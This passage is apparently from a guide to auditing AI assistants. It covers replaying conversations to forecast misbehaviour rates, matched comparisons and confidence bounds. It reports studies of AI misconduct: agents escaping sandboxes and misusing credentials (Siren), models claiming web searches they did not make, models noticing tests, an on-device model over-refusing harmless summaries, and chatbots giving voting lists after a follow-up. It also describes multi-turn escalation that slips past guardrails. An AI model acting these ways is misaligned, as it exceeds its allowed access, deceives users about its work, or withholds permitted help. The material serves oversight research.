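3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the judge's instructions for each kind, and measure how often each one occurs in the new answers. These rates are the forecasts.
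5. After release, run the same judges on real conversations with the new model. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts came.

Suppose the bank wants to replace its model. Last month a customer reported a lost card, passed the identity check and then asked whether to move her savings into a fund. The old model offered to refer her to an adviser. The bank would keep the conversation up to her question, have the new model answer it, and pass that answer to the judge for the advice norm.

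The forecast therefore combines the old mix of contexts, P, with the new model's behaviour, w:

forecast = Σ P(c) · w(c).

The rate after release is Σ Q(c) · w(c), where the new mix Q replaces P. If the environment is faithful and the sample is large, any error in the forecast comes from the difference between P and Q.

Freezing the judge makes the comparison in the fifth step fair, but the comparison can't reveal errors that the judge makes both before and after release. If the judge misses half of all violations both times, the forecast can match the later measurement exactly while both figures are half the true rate. Williams and colleagues reused judges that OpenAI had already validated, and acknowledge that these may be imperfect.

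### How accurate the forecasts were

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 it forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of tools. The analyses of earlier releases were retrospective.

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the test environment more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results rest on the April forecasts, which the researchers couldn't have fitted to the outcomes.

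They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One converts a model's score on the Challenging Prompts into an expected rate, using the relationship between scores and rates in earlier models. The other assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The table shows cases per 100,000 answers for seven of the 20 categories, including those with the closest and worst forecasts.

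| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Deployment simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the three changes of model, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and the Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Part of this gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the 13 changes. No model failed a challenging prompt on extremism, so the Challenging Prompts predicted no change and missed all three. When small changes are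 included, the gap is smaller, with the simulation right on 20 of 27 directions and the Challenging Prompts on 16.

The forecast rates also tracked the real ones, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and release. Since the real rates run from about one to several hundred per 100,000, a high correlation mainly shows that the method distinguishes common failures from rare ones. The typical error is more useful to an auditor. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

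Deployment simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score across all 20 was no better (p = 0.66). Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to those of GPT-5.2, and last month's figure is hard to beat when little has changed. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the other nine. An auditor can't know beforehand which rates will change, and a simulation that predicts a large change could be wrong. The bank would benefit from computing both last month's rate and the simulated rate, then investigating any category where they differ widely.

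The forecasts had a narrower lead over the Challenging Prompts on exact rates, coming closer in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found and corrected a mistake in how they had calculated that baseline and another in a GPT-5.2 rate. Both mistakes had favoured their method. They advise against treating the 0.047 as confirmation. With the original forecasts from before the release, the p-value was 0.13.

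The forecasts were least accurate for calculator hacking, a behaviour first seen in GPT-5.1 in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The forecast also implied a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

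Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the third step, the search for new misbehaviour. When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, the automated audit found this behaviour, which nobody had listed at the time. It is the only new kind of misalignment they know of in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases, so the search has passed one test, on a fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind would occur more than about 3 times per 100,000 answers, and the audit after release found none.

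### Changed conversations and unfaithful replays

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model differently or because the test environment doesn't behave like the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on openings from its own real conversations. This gives three rates to compare: GPT-5.4 on old openings (the forecast), GPT-5.4 on its own openings, and GPT-5.4 in actual use. The error then splits into two factors:

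forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate on own openings) × (rate on own openings / real rate).

The first factor reflects the change in conversations, because the model and the test environment are the same. The second reflects the environment, because the conversations come from the same period of use and only the way of running the model differs. The two factors can partly cancel. If changed conversations double the forecast and a faulty environment halves it, the forecast will look right by accident.

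The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the test software and the software that serves ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 when the company simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. OpenAI also forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour by comparing simulations of the old and new models, so that any distortion common to both would cancel out. The comparison predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall, but a 40% rise in sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. The fifth step requires the measurement to stay the same until the outcomes arrive, but OpenAI had changed its simulation too much to check its earlier forecasts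 for GPT-5.5 fairly.

The small effect of changed conversations may not carry over to other products. ChatGPT's users talked to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in much the same way, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. The bank saw a larger shift when its share of Spanish conversations grew from 5% to 40%. If it had replayed its old conversations to test the update that doubled the Spanish violation rate, it would have forecast an overall rate of 0.195%, less than a quarter of the 0.86% that followed. A bank that expects such growth can report a separate forecast for each language and combine them using the language mix it expects.

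The sampling period also matters. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long window and later concluded that the most recent ones might have been better. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so changes in the users may not explain all of the variation.

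### Replaying conversations that involve tools

Conversations that involve tools are much harder to replay faithfully. If the old model looked up an account on 3 May, a new model that makes the same request in June may get a different balance. Letting an unreleased model use live systems would be dangerous, since it might leak information or delete something while being tested for that behaviour.

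Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. The simulating model could see the original conversation, run commands in a copy of the code as it had stood at the time, and search a database of past tool calls. It also had read-only access to network services.

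To test how realistic these responses were, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the instructions for the simulator and the detector over eight rounds, and they used only tasks for which they had the complete code, so other tasks might be harder to imitate. They also replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones.

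OpenAI has continued to use simulation for internal coding work, and found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 such tasks. The bank's account tool is simpler than a programmer's computer. A simulated version could answer repeated requests from the log and new ones from a frozen copy of the test accounts, and it would have to record the time of each identity check for the judge.

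### Whether models take replays for tests

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues measured how often this might happen with GPT-5.2 by having separate copies of the model examine its conversations and written reasoning. They compared real conversations, replays and several conventional tests. The last column below covers two groups of alignment tests, which check for scheming and for cheating on tasks.

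| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning discusses oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9–76.0% |

The detector also recognized at least 98.9% of conversations from ordinary capability tests, mostly by obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Its false alarms in real conversations largely involved users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

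Replays therefore come far closer to real use than conventional tests do. However, this comparison replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations, whereas a real forecast gives a new model conversation openings that contain an older model's answers. The figures don't show whether a new model would notice the difference.

Starting from real conversations can also make targeted tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* describes LURE, a method that replays a real session with an agent and adds a test request at the end. The bank could use this method to add a balance request to conversations in which the customer never passed the identity check. This would test a rare situation realistically, but it wouldn't measure how often violations occur in real use.

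### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors usually have no access to a company's logs. Williams and colleagues tested whether these auditors could use WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to release their chats. The researchers regenerated the last answer in 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models and compared the results with the models' real rates.

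Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also tested withholding the model's reasoning from the judge, since outsiders usually can't see it. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

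*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations were two to three years old. But overall, errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks than in the rest. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error for the category of models concealing their uncertainty.

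A public dataset also lets people compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates synthetic conversations, the two rankings were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.97). The WildChat ranking may also predict serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults such as inaccuracy. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which. They also concede that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, and the second judge, which gave almost the same order, was also an OpenAI model.

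### What the sample leaves out

The main study used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats, OpenAI employees, Codex, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. If the bank rents its model through the API, its customers' conversations were not in the sample, so OpenAI's forecasts don't cover the bank's assistant and the bank would have to run its own replay.

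The bank's logs would also leave out customers who refuse to let it keep their conversations, and these may be the ones with the most sensitive questions. If, to protect privacy, the bank deletes names and balances before a replay, it has to replace them with consistent fictional ones, or the judge will have no account details to look for.

The method also misses very rare failures. In OpenAI's experiments, it couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and a bank with far fewer logs could measure only more common behaviour. Sampling riskier conversations more heavily would help, provided the auditor corrects the estimated rate for the oversampling. OpenAI has since introduced LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the conversations most worth evaluating.

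A replay also can't show how users respond to a new model, because it keeps their messages fixed. The customer who asked about a fund wrote her question after reading the old assistant's answers. If the new assistant explains funds more fully, she might ask which fund suits her, and the violation might come in the next answer. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates, but simulated customers may not behave as real ones would.

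Some evidence of failure appears only in users' replies. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to find unknown misbehaviour from users' responses. For example, a customer who replies "I never told you my account number" may alert the bank to a leak that no judge was looking for. A replay misses this evidence because it ends at the regenerated answer, before any customer has read it.

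## Comparing behaviour across users, conversations and deployment settings

Replaying a bank's old conversations gives one violation rate for its whole mix of customers and topics, but it can't explain that rate. If the model violates norms more often with Spanish speakers than with English speakers, the cause may be the language itself or the topics and length of their conversations. To find out whether a feature matters, an auditor has to change that feature and keep everything else the same.

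### Matched pairs

In a matched comparison, the auditor runs the same request in two contexts that differ in one feature and grades both answers against the norm. Suppose the bank wants to add a line to its system prompt asking the assistant to sound friendlier. The auditor takes 2,000 customers' requests and runs each one with the old prompt and with the new one.

| | New prompt: violation | New prompt: no violation | Total |
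|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt: violation | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Old prompt: no violation | 30 | 1,910 | 1,940 |
| Total | 80 | 1,920 | 2,000 |

The violation rate rises from 3% to 4%. In 1,960 pairs both versions had the same result, so all the evidence about the direction of the change comes from the other 40. Only the new prompt led to a violation in 30 of them, and only the old one in 10. The rise is the difference divided by the number of pairs:

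(30 − 10) / 2,000 = 1 percentage point.

If the new line had no effect, each of the 40 pairs would be equally likely to fall on either side. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would then be about 0.002, which is the two-sided p-value from McNemar's test. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 0.4 to 1.6 points.

Without the matching, the same totals would be much weaker evidence. If the auditor had found 60 violations running the old prompt on 2,000 requests and 80 running the new prompt on 2,000 different requests, the p-value would be about 0.09. Part of the difference could come from one set happening to contain harder requests.

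Because a model's answers are partly random, some pairs would differ even if the auditor ran the old prompt twice, so no single pair shows that the new line caused a violation. McNemar's test allows for this randomness, but it assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor made the 2,000 requests by rewording the same 50, they would contain much less information than 2,000 independent requests. An auditor who tests many features also needs a stricter significance threshold, since some will look harmful by chance.

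Rates of rare violations are harder to compare. If a change tripled a violation rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, an auditor with 2,000 pairs could expect about 2 violations before the change and 6 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Auditors therefore often choose requests that come close to breaking the norm. These requests can show whether a change makes the assistant worse, but the size of the effect applies only to requests of that kind.

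Some changes in context, such as the user passing an identity check, should change the model's answer. The auditor therefore judges each answer by what the norm requires in that context and counts only violations, not every difference between answers.

### Features that act together

Changing one feature at a time can miss a problem that appears only when two features change. In a crossed design, the auditor tests every combination. Suppose the bank is adding the tool that displays fund prices and wants to know how this affects the advice norm in its two main languages. The auditor runs each request in four versions and finds these violation rates:

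| | Without the price tool | With the price tool |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Spanish | 1.5% | 4.0% |

An auditor who tested the tool only in English, and Spanish only without the tool, would find two rises of half a point. Adding them up would suggest a rate of 2.0% for Spanish speakers with the tool, but the actual rate is twice that. The extra two points are the *interaction* between the features:

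4.0 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.0 percentage points.

Measuring an interaction as precisely as the tool's average effect takes roughly four times as many conversations, because the estimate combines four rates, each with its own sampling error. The number of versions also doubles with each new two-valued feature, so six such features give 64 versions. An auditor who can't test them all can run each request in a few randomly chosen versions, which is usually enough to estimate the effect of each feature and of the most important pairs.

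### Country, language, age and vulnerability

Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Compass*, used a crossed design to test how three models handle social norms from different countries. The norms include one from Sudan about how punctual a guest should be and one from Canada against discussing personal wealth unless invited to. For each norm, they created 40 prompts by combining four kinds of request, such as asking for a recommendation or an explanation, with five scenarios and two wordings, one of which named the country. In some scenarios the user challenged the norm or nudged the model to break it, and in a control scenario the norm was irrelevant.

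The study distinguished norms that govern how people treat each other, which a model should respect when it advises someone, from norms that govern the model's own manner towards the user. One judge model picked out the norms relevant to each prompt, and a second judged whether the answer violated them. The table shows the violation rates.

| Model | Norms between people, country not named | Country named | Norms for the model's own manner, country not named | Country named |
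|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

For norms between people, naming the country lowered Gemini's violation rate by six points, left GPT-4o's unchanged and raised Claude's by three. The average across the three models fell from about 13.7% to 12.7%, so an auditor who reported only the average would have concluded that naming the country hardly matters. A bank that learns its customers' countries from their accounts has to test its own model, because it can't assume that passing this information to the model will help.

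The exact figures deserve caution because all three models are several generations old, and Cheng and colleagues leave checking the judges against human experts to future work. Naming the country could also affect the judge that picks the relevant norms, which could change the measured rate even if the model's answers were no better or worse.

All three models violated norms from Western countries, such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden, less often than norms from China or South Korea. This country comparison is weaker evidence about the models than the comparison of wordings, because each country has its own norms and therefore its own prompts. The models may know less about South Korea, but the South Korean norms in the dataset may also be harder to follow, or the judges may apply them less accurately.

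Language raises a similar problem, which translation can partly solve. In the bank's first audit, the violation rate was 0.1% in English conversations and 1% in Spanish ones. Suppose the auditor translates the English speakers' requests into Spanish, runs both versions and finds violation rates of 0.1% in English and 0.3% in Spanish. Language accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the 0.9-point gap. The other 0.7 points come from what Spanish speakers ask and how they ask it, and improving the model's Spanish might not remove them. A bilingual person should check that the translations keep the tone of the originals, since a blunt request can become a polite one. The auditor also needs the judge's error rates in both languages.

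When auditors vary a user's age, it matters whether they change the message or the account. A bank customer who types "I'm 15" changes only the message, whereas an account registered to a 15-year-old may come with a different system prompt, stricter filters or fewer tools. A tester who only types the sentence learns how the model reacts to it but may never trigger the protections the bank has built for teenagers. A crossed design that varies both the stated age and the account would also cover a teenager using a parent's account, where only the message reveals their age.

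A different norm may apply when a customer mentions a vulnerability. Suppose two customers ask how to get their savings out of a fixed-term account, and one adds that he has just lost his job and can't sleep. A short answer about the withdrawal fee may be fine for the other customer but inadequate for him if the bank's rules require the assistant to mention its support team. An auditor who graded both answers only against the general rule would miss this difference.

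### Length and history

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, the chatbot might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

Longer conversations contain more violations because they have more turns, but the chance of a violation per turn may also rise. An auditor can test for this by placing the same request at the start of a conversation and after twenty earlier turns, then grading only the answer to that request. If the violation rate is the same in both positions, long conversations are riskier only because they have more turns.

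The auditor has to decide whether to fix the earlier turns in advance or let the model under test write its own answers. Fixed turns make the pairs match exactly, but they include answers the model didn't write. Letting the model write its own answers makes the conversation more realistic, but gives each run a different history. The topic of the earlier turns also affects what the comparison tests. Twenty turns about lost cards test the effect of length, while twenty turns about pensions also test whether the assistant drifts from general explanations towards advice.

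A single follow-up message can be enough to get a chatbot to answer a question it has just declined. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test in which reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter and sent five chatbots identical prompts asking whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. When the reporters wrote that they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, four of them (Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI) gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates to match their views. Gemini did not. For these four, the follow-up affected whether they gave a list, but the change of political persona did not. A test that stopped after the first answer would have recorded five refusals. A few conversations per chatbot are too few to estimate a rate, but the bank could easily adapt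 the method to a customer who says she has no time to read about funds and just wants the name of one.

In other cases no single message looks wrong. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this conversational risk accumulation. A user might split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, or collect facts about a person that together identify them. At the bank, a customer might ask what bonds are, then how people near retirement usually invest, then which of the bank's funds hold mostly bonds. Each answer could pass as a general explanation, but together they come close to a recommendation, which a judge that sees one answer at a time can't detect.

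Mishra and colleagues also show how easily differences unrelated to harm can distort a comparison of conversations. They use CoSafe, a dataset of 1,800 conversations in which those labelled as gradual escalations have three user messages and the others have one, so a program could separate the two groups perfectly by counting messages. In their own benchmark, they therefore gave every conversation eight turns and paired each harmful one with a harmless one on the same topic. The matching was still imperfect, because the harmless conversations in one group were about famous historical figures such as Marie Curie. A detector that looked for names of people and places could find more of them in those conversations than in the harmful ones.

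Their results also matter for choosing a judge. They tested Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and measured how often it rated a harmful conversation as riskier than a harmless one. It did so nearly 100% of the time on software-generated conversations, but only 69.5% of the time on a set of 972 conversations in which people had written the attacks. Another such model, Qwen3Guard, scored 99.7% on the same set. The harmful and harmless conversations in that set come from different collections, so the scores could partly reflect a detector's ability to tell the collections apart. But Llama Guard's score dropped enough that the bank should check its judge on long conversations that people wrote.

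### Stated rules and added tools

Operators can change the system prompt and the tools at any time. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested the effect of both at Anthropic. Programming agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks they can reach. Sandboxes sometimes have flaws, and earlier in 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Siren measures whether a model leaves its sandbox when it could easily do so.

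The test has more than 1,700 scenarios built on 26 sandboxes. Each sandbox has an easy-to-find configuration error or publicly known vulnerability, so the result depends mainly on the model's choices and much less on its skill. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), the model receives a routine system administration task, which in some scenarios it can't finish from inside the sandbox. Something that would help, such as a password, a file or an imitation internet service, is outside. The instructions may stress urgency or ask the model to search thoroughly. Judge models rejected any wording that gave permission to leave.

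O'Rahilly and Kaviani ran six Claude models without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. The four most recent looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. In 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, they misused what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. The two older models did this more often, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 25.8%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports these misuse figures as the share of cases in which the models "went rogue". If looking outside the sandbox counted as the violation, the rate for the recent models would be more than ten times higher. Anthropic says none of the figures estimate how often this happens in real use, since the scenarios are designed to tempt the model.

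The researchers then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the system prompt. The rules forbid, for example, reading files on the host computer or using credentials unrelated to the task, and they require the model to stop and report when it lacks access it needs. This text made the models reach outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. The four recent models did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did in nearly a quarter, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. Since the text cut the rate by at least 68%, Mythos 5 must have reached outside in around 70% of scenarios or more without it. The percentage reduction is therefore of little use to an operator who doesn't know the original violation rate.

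Part of the improvement may come from clarity, because the models previously had to infer that looking around outside was unwelcome and the change told them so explicitly. Either way, the instruction is worth including, since a few sentences in a system prompt take almost no effort to add. The audit then covers the assistant with those sentences in place. If the bank tests its assistant with a rule in the prompt and an engineer later deletes that rule to save space, the results no longer apply.

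Giving the models a tool for reporting a flaw to the people running the sandbox also helped, reducing the share of scenarios in which they reached outside by 7 to 33 percentage points. With a second tool that showed whether another model had already reported the flaw, the recent models reached outside in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios. In the simulated financial system described earlier, by contrast, some models broke rules only after they had tools. A model can break a norm in a new way with a tool that moves money, but a reporting tool gives it something acceptable to do when it gets stuck. The bank's equivalent would be a button that passes the customer to a member of staff.

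The four recent models' reasoning mentioned a possible test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, and the two older models' reasoning did so in 29% to 36%. Anthropic can't tell whether the recent models behave better because they suspect a test or because of their training. This mostly weakens the comparison between old and new models. Comparing the same model with and without the rules is more reliable, unless the rules themselves make the scenario look more like a test.

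The bank could build a small version of Siren for its account tool. The auditor would misconfigure a test copy of the tool so it can open any customer's account. A verified customer then asks whether a payment to her brother has arrived, and the auditor checks whether the assistant opens the brother's account. Running each scenario with and without a sentence that forbids opening other customers' accounts would show how much the sentence reduces violations, and whether the assistant also needs a technical barrier.

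### The developer interface and the public product

Outside testers often use a model's API because it lets them automate thousands of questions. The public product may have a different system prompt, filters or search tools, and companies sometimes dismiss unfavourable results for this reason.

In January 2024, election officials and AI researchers tested five models on questions about voting. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) reports that they sent the questions through the companies' APIs and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate. Meta objected that they had tested Llama 2, a model for developers. According to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, the company said that when it sent the same prompts to Meta AI, its consumer product, most answers directed users to official sources.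 If so, the test accurately measured Llama 2's behaviour but provided little evidence of what Meta AI users would see.

Before the November 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search products on questions that voters really ask. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. NPR reports that results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude gave one tester Michigan registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

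Anthropic replied that part of the research had used its API, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them comparable. This comparison addresses the objection directly, but the strength of its evidence depends on how many questions it included. Suppose the testers had asked 100 questions both ways, and Claude had answered 10 incorrectly only through the API and another 10 incorrectly only on the web. The estimated difference in accuracy would be zero, but the 95% interval would extend about nine percentage points either way. With 2,000 questions and the same proportions, it would extend about two points. A finding of no difference is therefore useful only when reported with the largest difference the test could have missed.

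The API result may be more relevant to the bank. The bank builds its assistant on the API, so it doesn't get any safeguards the provider adds to its own app unless the bank recreates them.

### The configuration that developers get

A similar gap exists for models that run on phones and laptops. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audits the on-device model that Apple makes available to app developers. Apple publishes results for a private version adapted to specific tasks such as summarization, but developers get the general model. Apps that use it often have no server-side filter, so users see whatever the model writes.

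In an audit by Pandey and colleagues, the same model looked too permissive on one task and too cautious on another. It confidently made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist, compared with 7% to 26% for three small open models. Yet it refused 18.4% of 310 harmless requests for summaries, while the other three refused none. It refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions with real answers, so it wasn't cautious on every task. When it did write summaries, they were more faithful to the source text than those of the other three.

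Apple's more permissive mode for developers had almost no effect on refusals for these summaries. The researchers ran 304 items with and without it and compared the results with McNemar's test. The refusal rate went from 18.8% to 18.4%, and only one item changed. Comparing individual items gives stronger evidence than comparing totals, because similar totals can hide many refusals that moved from some requests to others.

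The comparison with the other models is less controlled, since those ran on a remote service and the Apple model ran on a laptop. Pandey and colleagues tested one possible cause of the differences by making the other models' answers more random. Those models' error rates changed by at most 3.5 points, and Apple's model still came last on the measures of confidence and made-up answers. The researchers treat the remaining differences in how the models run as a confound and base their main claims on comparisons within the Apple model.

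One change to the setup that did reduce violations was adding a wrapper, software around the model that asks each question several times and withholds the answer when the replies disagree. Confident made-up answers fell from 75% to 3%, and accuracy on the questions the model still answered rose from 43% to 83%. However, the wrapper uses more computing and leaves more questions unanswered. If the bank used one to stop its assistant inventing fees, the auditor would have to run the same matched pairs on questions the assistant used to answer correctly and count how many customers now get no answer.

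## Estimating a violation rate, and what finding no violations proves

Matched pairs can show that a change made an assistant worse, but a bank deciding whether to keep its assistant running also needs to know how often customers encounter violations. The auditor estimates this rate from a random sample of conversations. A different sample would give a slightly different estimate, so the estimate needs a *confidence bound*, a limit on the true rate calculated from the sample by a method that would be right for a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%.

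### From a count to an interval

Suppose the auditor grades 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds three violations, a rate of 0.1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding exactly k violations in n conversations is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

In 1934 C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson turned this binomial formula into an exact interval. If an auditor finds three violations in 3,000 conversations, the 95% interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%. If the true rate were at the upper limit, an auditor would find three or fewer violations only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower limit, three or more only 2.5% of the time.

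The top of that range is 14 times the bottom, even with 3,000 conversations graded, because the relative width depends mostly on the number of violations. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 failures in 360 safety cases, a rate of 3.6% with an exact interval of 1.9% to 6.1%. Claude had three failures in 90 cases, with an interval of 0.7% to 9.4%. The top of that interval is also about 14 times the bottom, as it is for the bank's three violations in 3,000 conversations.

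The bank can compare the interval with the highest violation rate it will accept. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of whether decision models keep to a promised error rate, calls the promise kept if the whole interval lies at or below the limit, broken if the whole interval lies above it, and undetermined otherwise. With three violations in 3,000, a limit of 0.5% is kept, 0.01% is broken, and 0.2% is undetermined. The audit reran its undetermined cases with 10,000 draws instead of 2,000, and the bank would likewise have to grade more conversations.

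### What a clean sample proves

Now suppose the bank fixes the faults behind these violations, and the auditor finds none in a fresh sample of 3,000. The estimated rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. Since the lower limit is zero, the auditor needs only an upper limit U and can put the whole 5% on that side. U is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

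The approximation, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If an audit finds no violations in 3,000 conversations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.1%, which still allows about 1,000 violations in a million conversations.

The table gives the bound for several sample sizes and, for each size, the chance that a system violating the norm in 0.1% of conversations would produce a sample with no violations.

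| Conversations, none with a violation | 95% upper bound | Violations allowed per million | Chance that a system with a 0.1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 | 59% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | practically 0% |

The row for 520 matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses AdvBench to argue that a clean test is good evidence about common violations and poor evidence about rare ones. The same is true of the bank's 3,000 conversations. A clean sample is about 4.5 times as likely if the true rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, which gives the bank reason to believe the lower figure. It is only 1.16 times as likely at 0.005% as at 0.01%, which hardly helps the bank decide between them. For the rarest and most serious harms,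 Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

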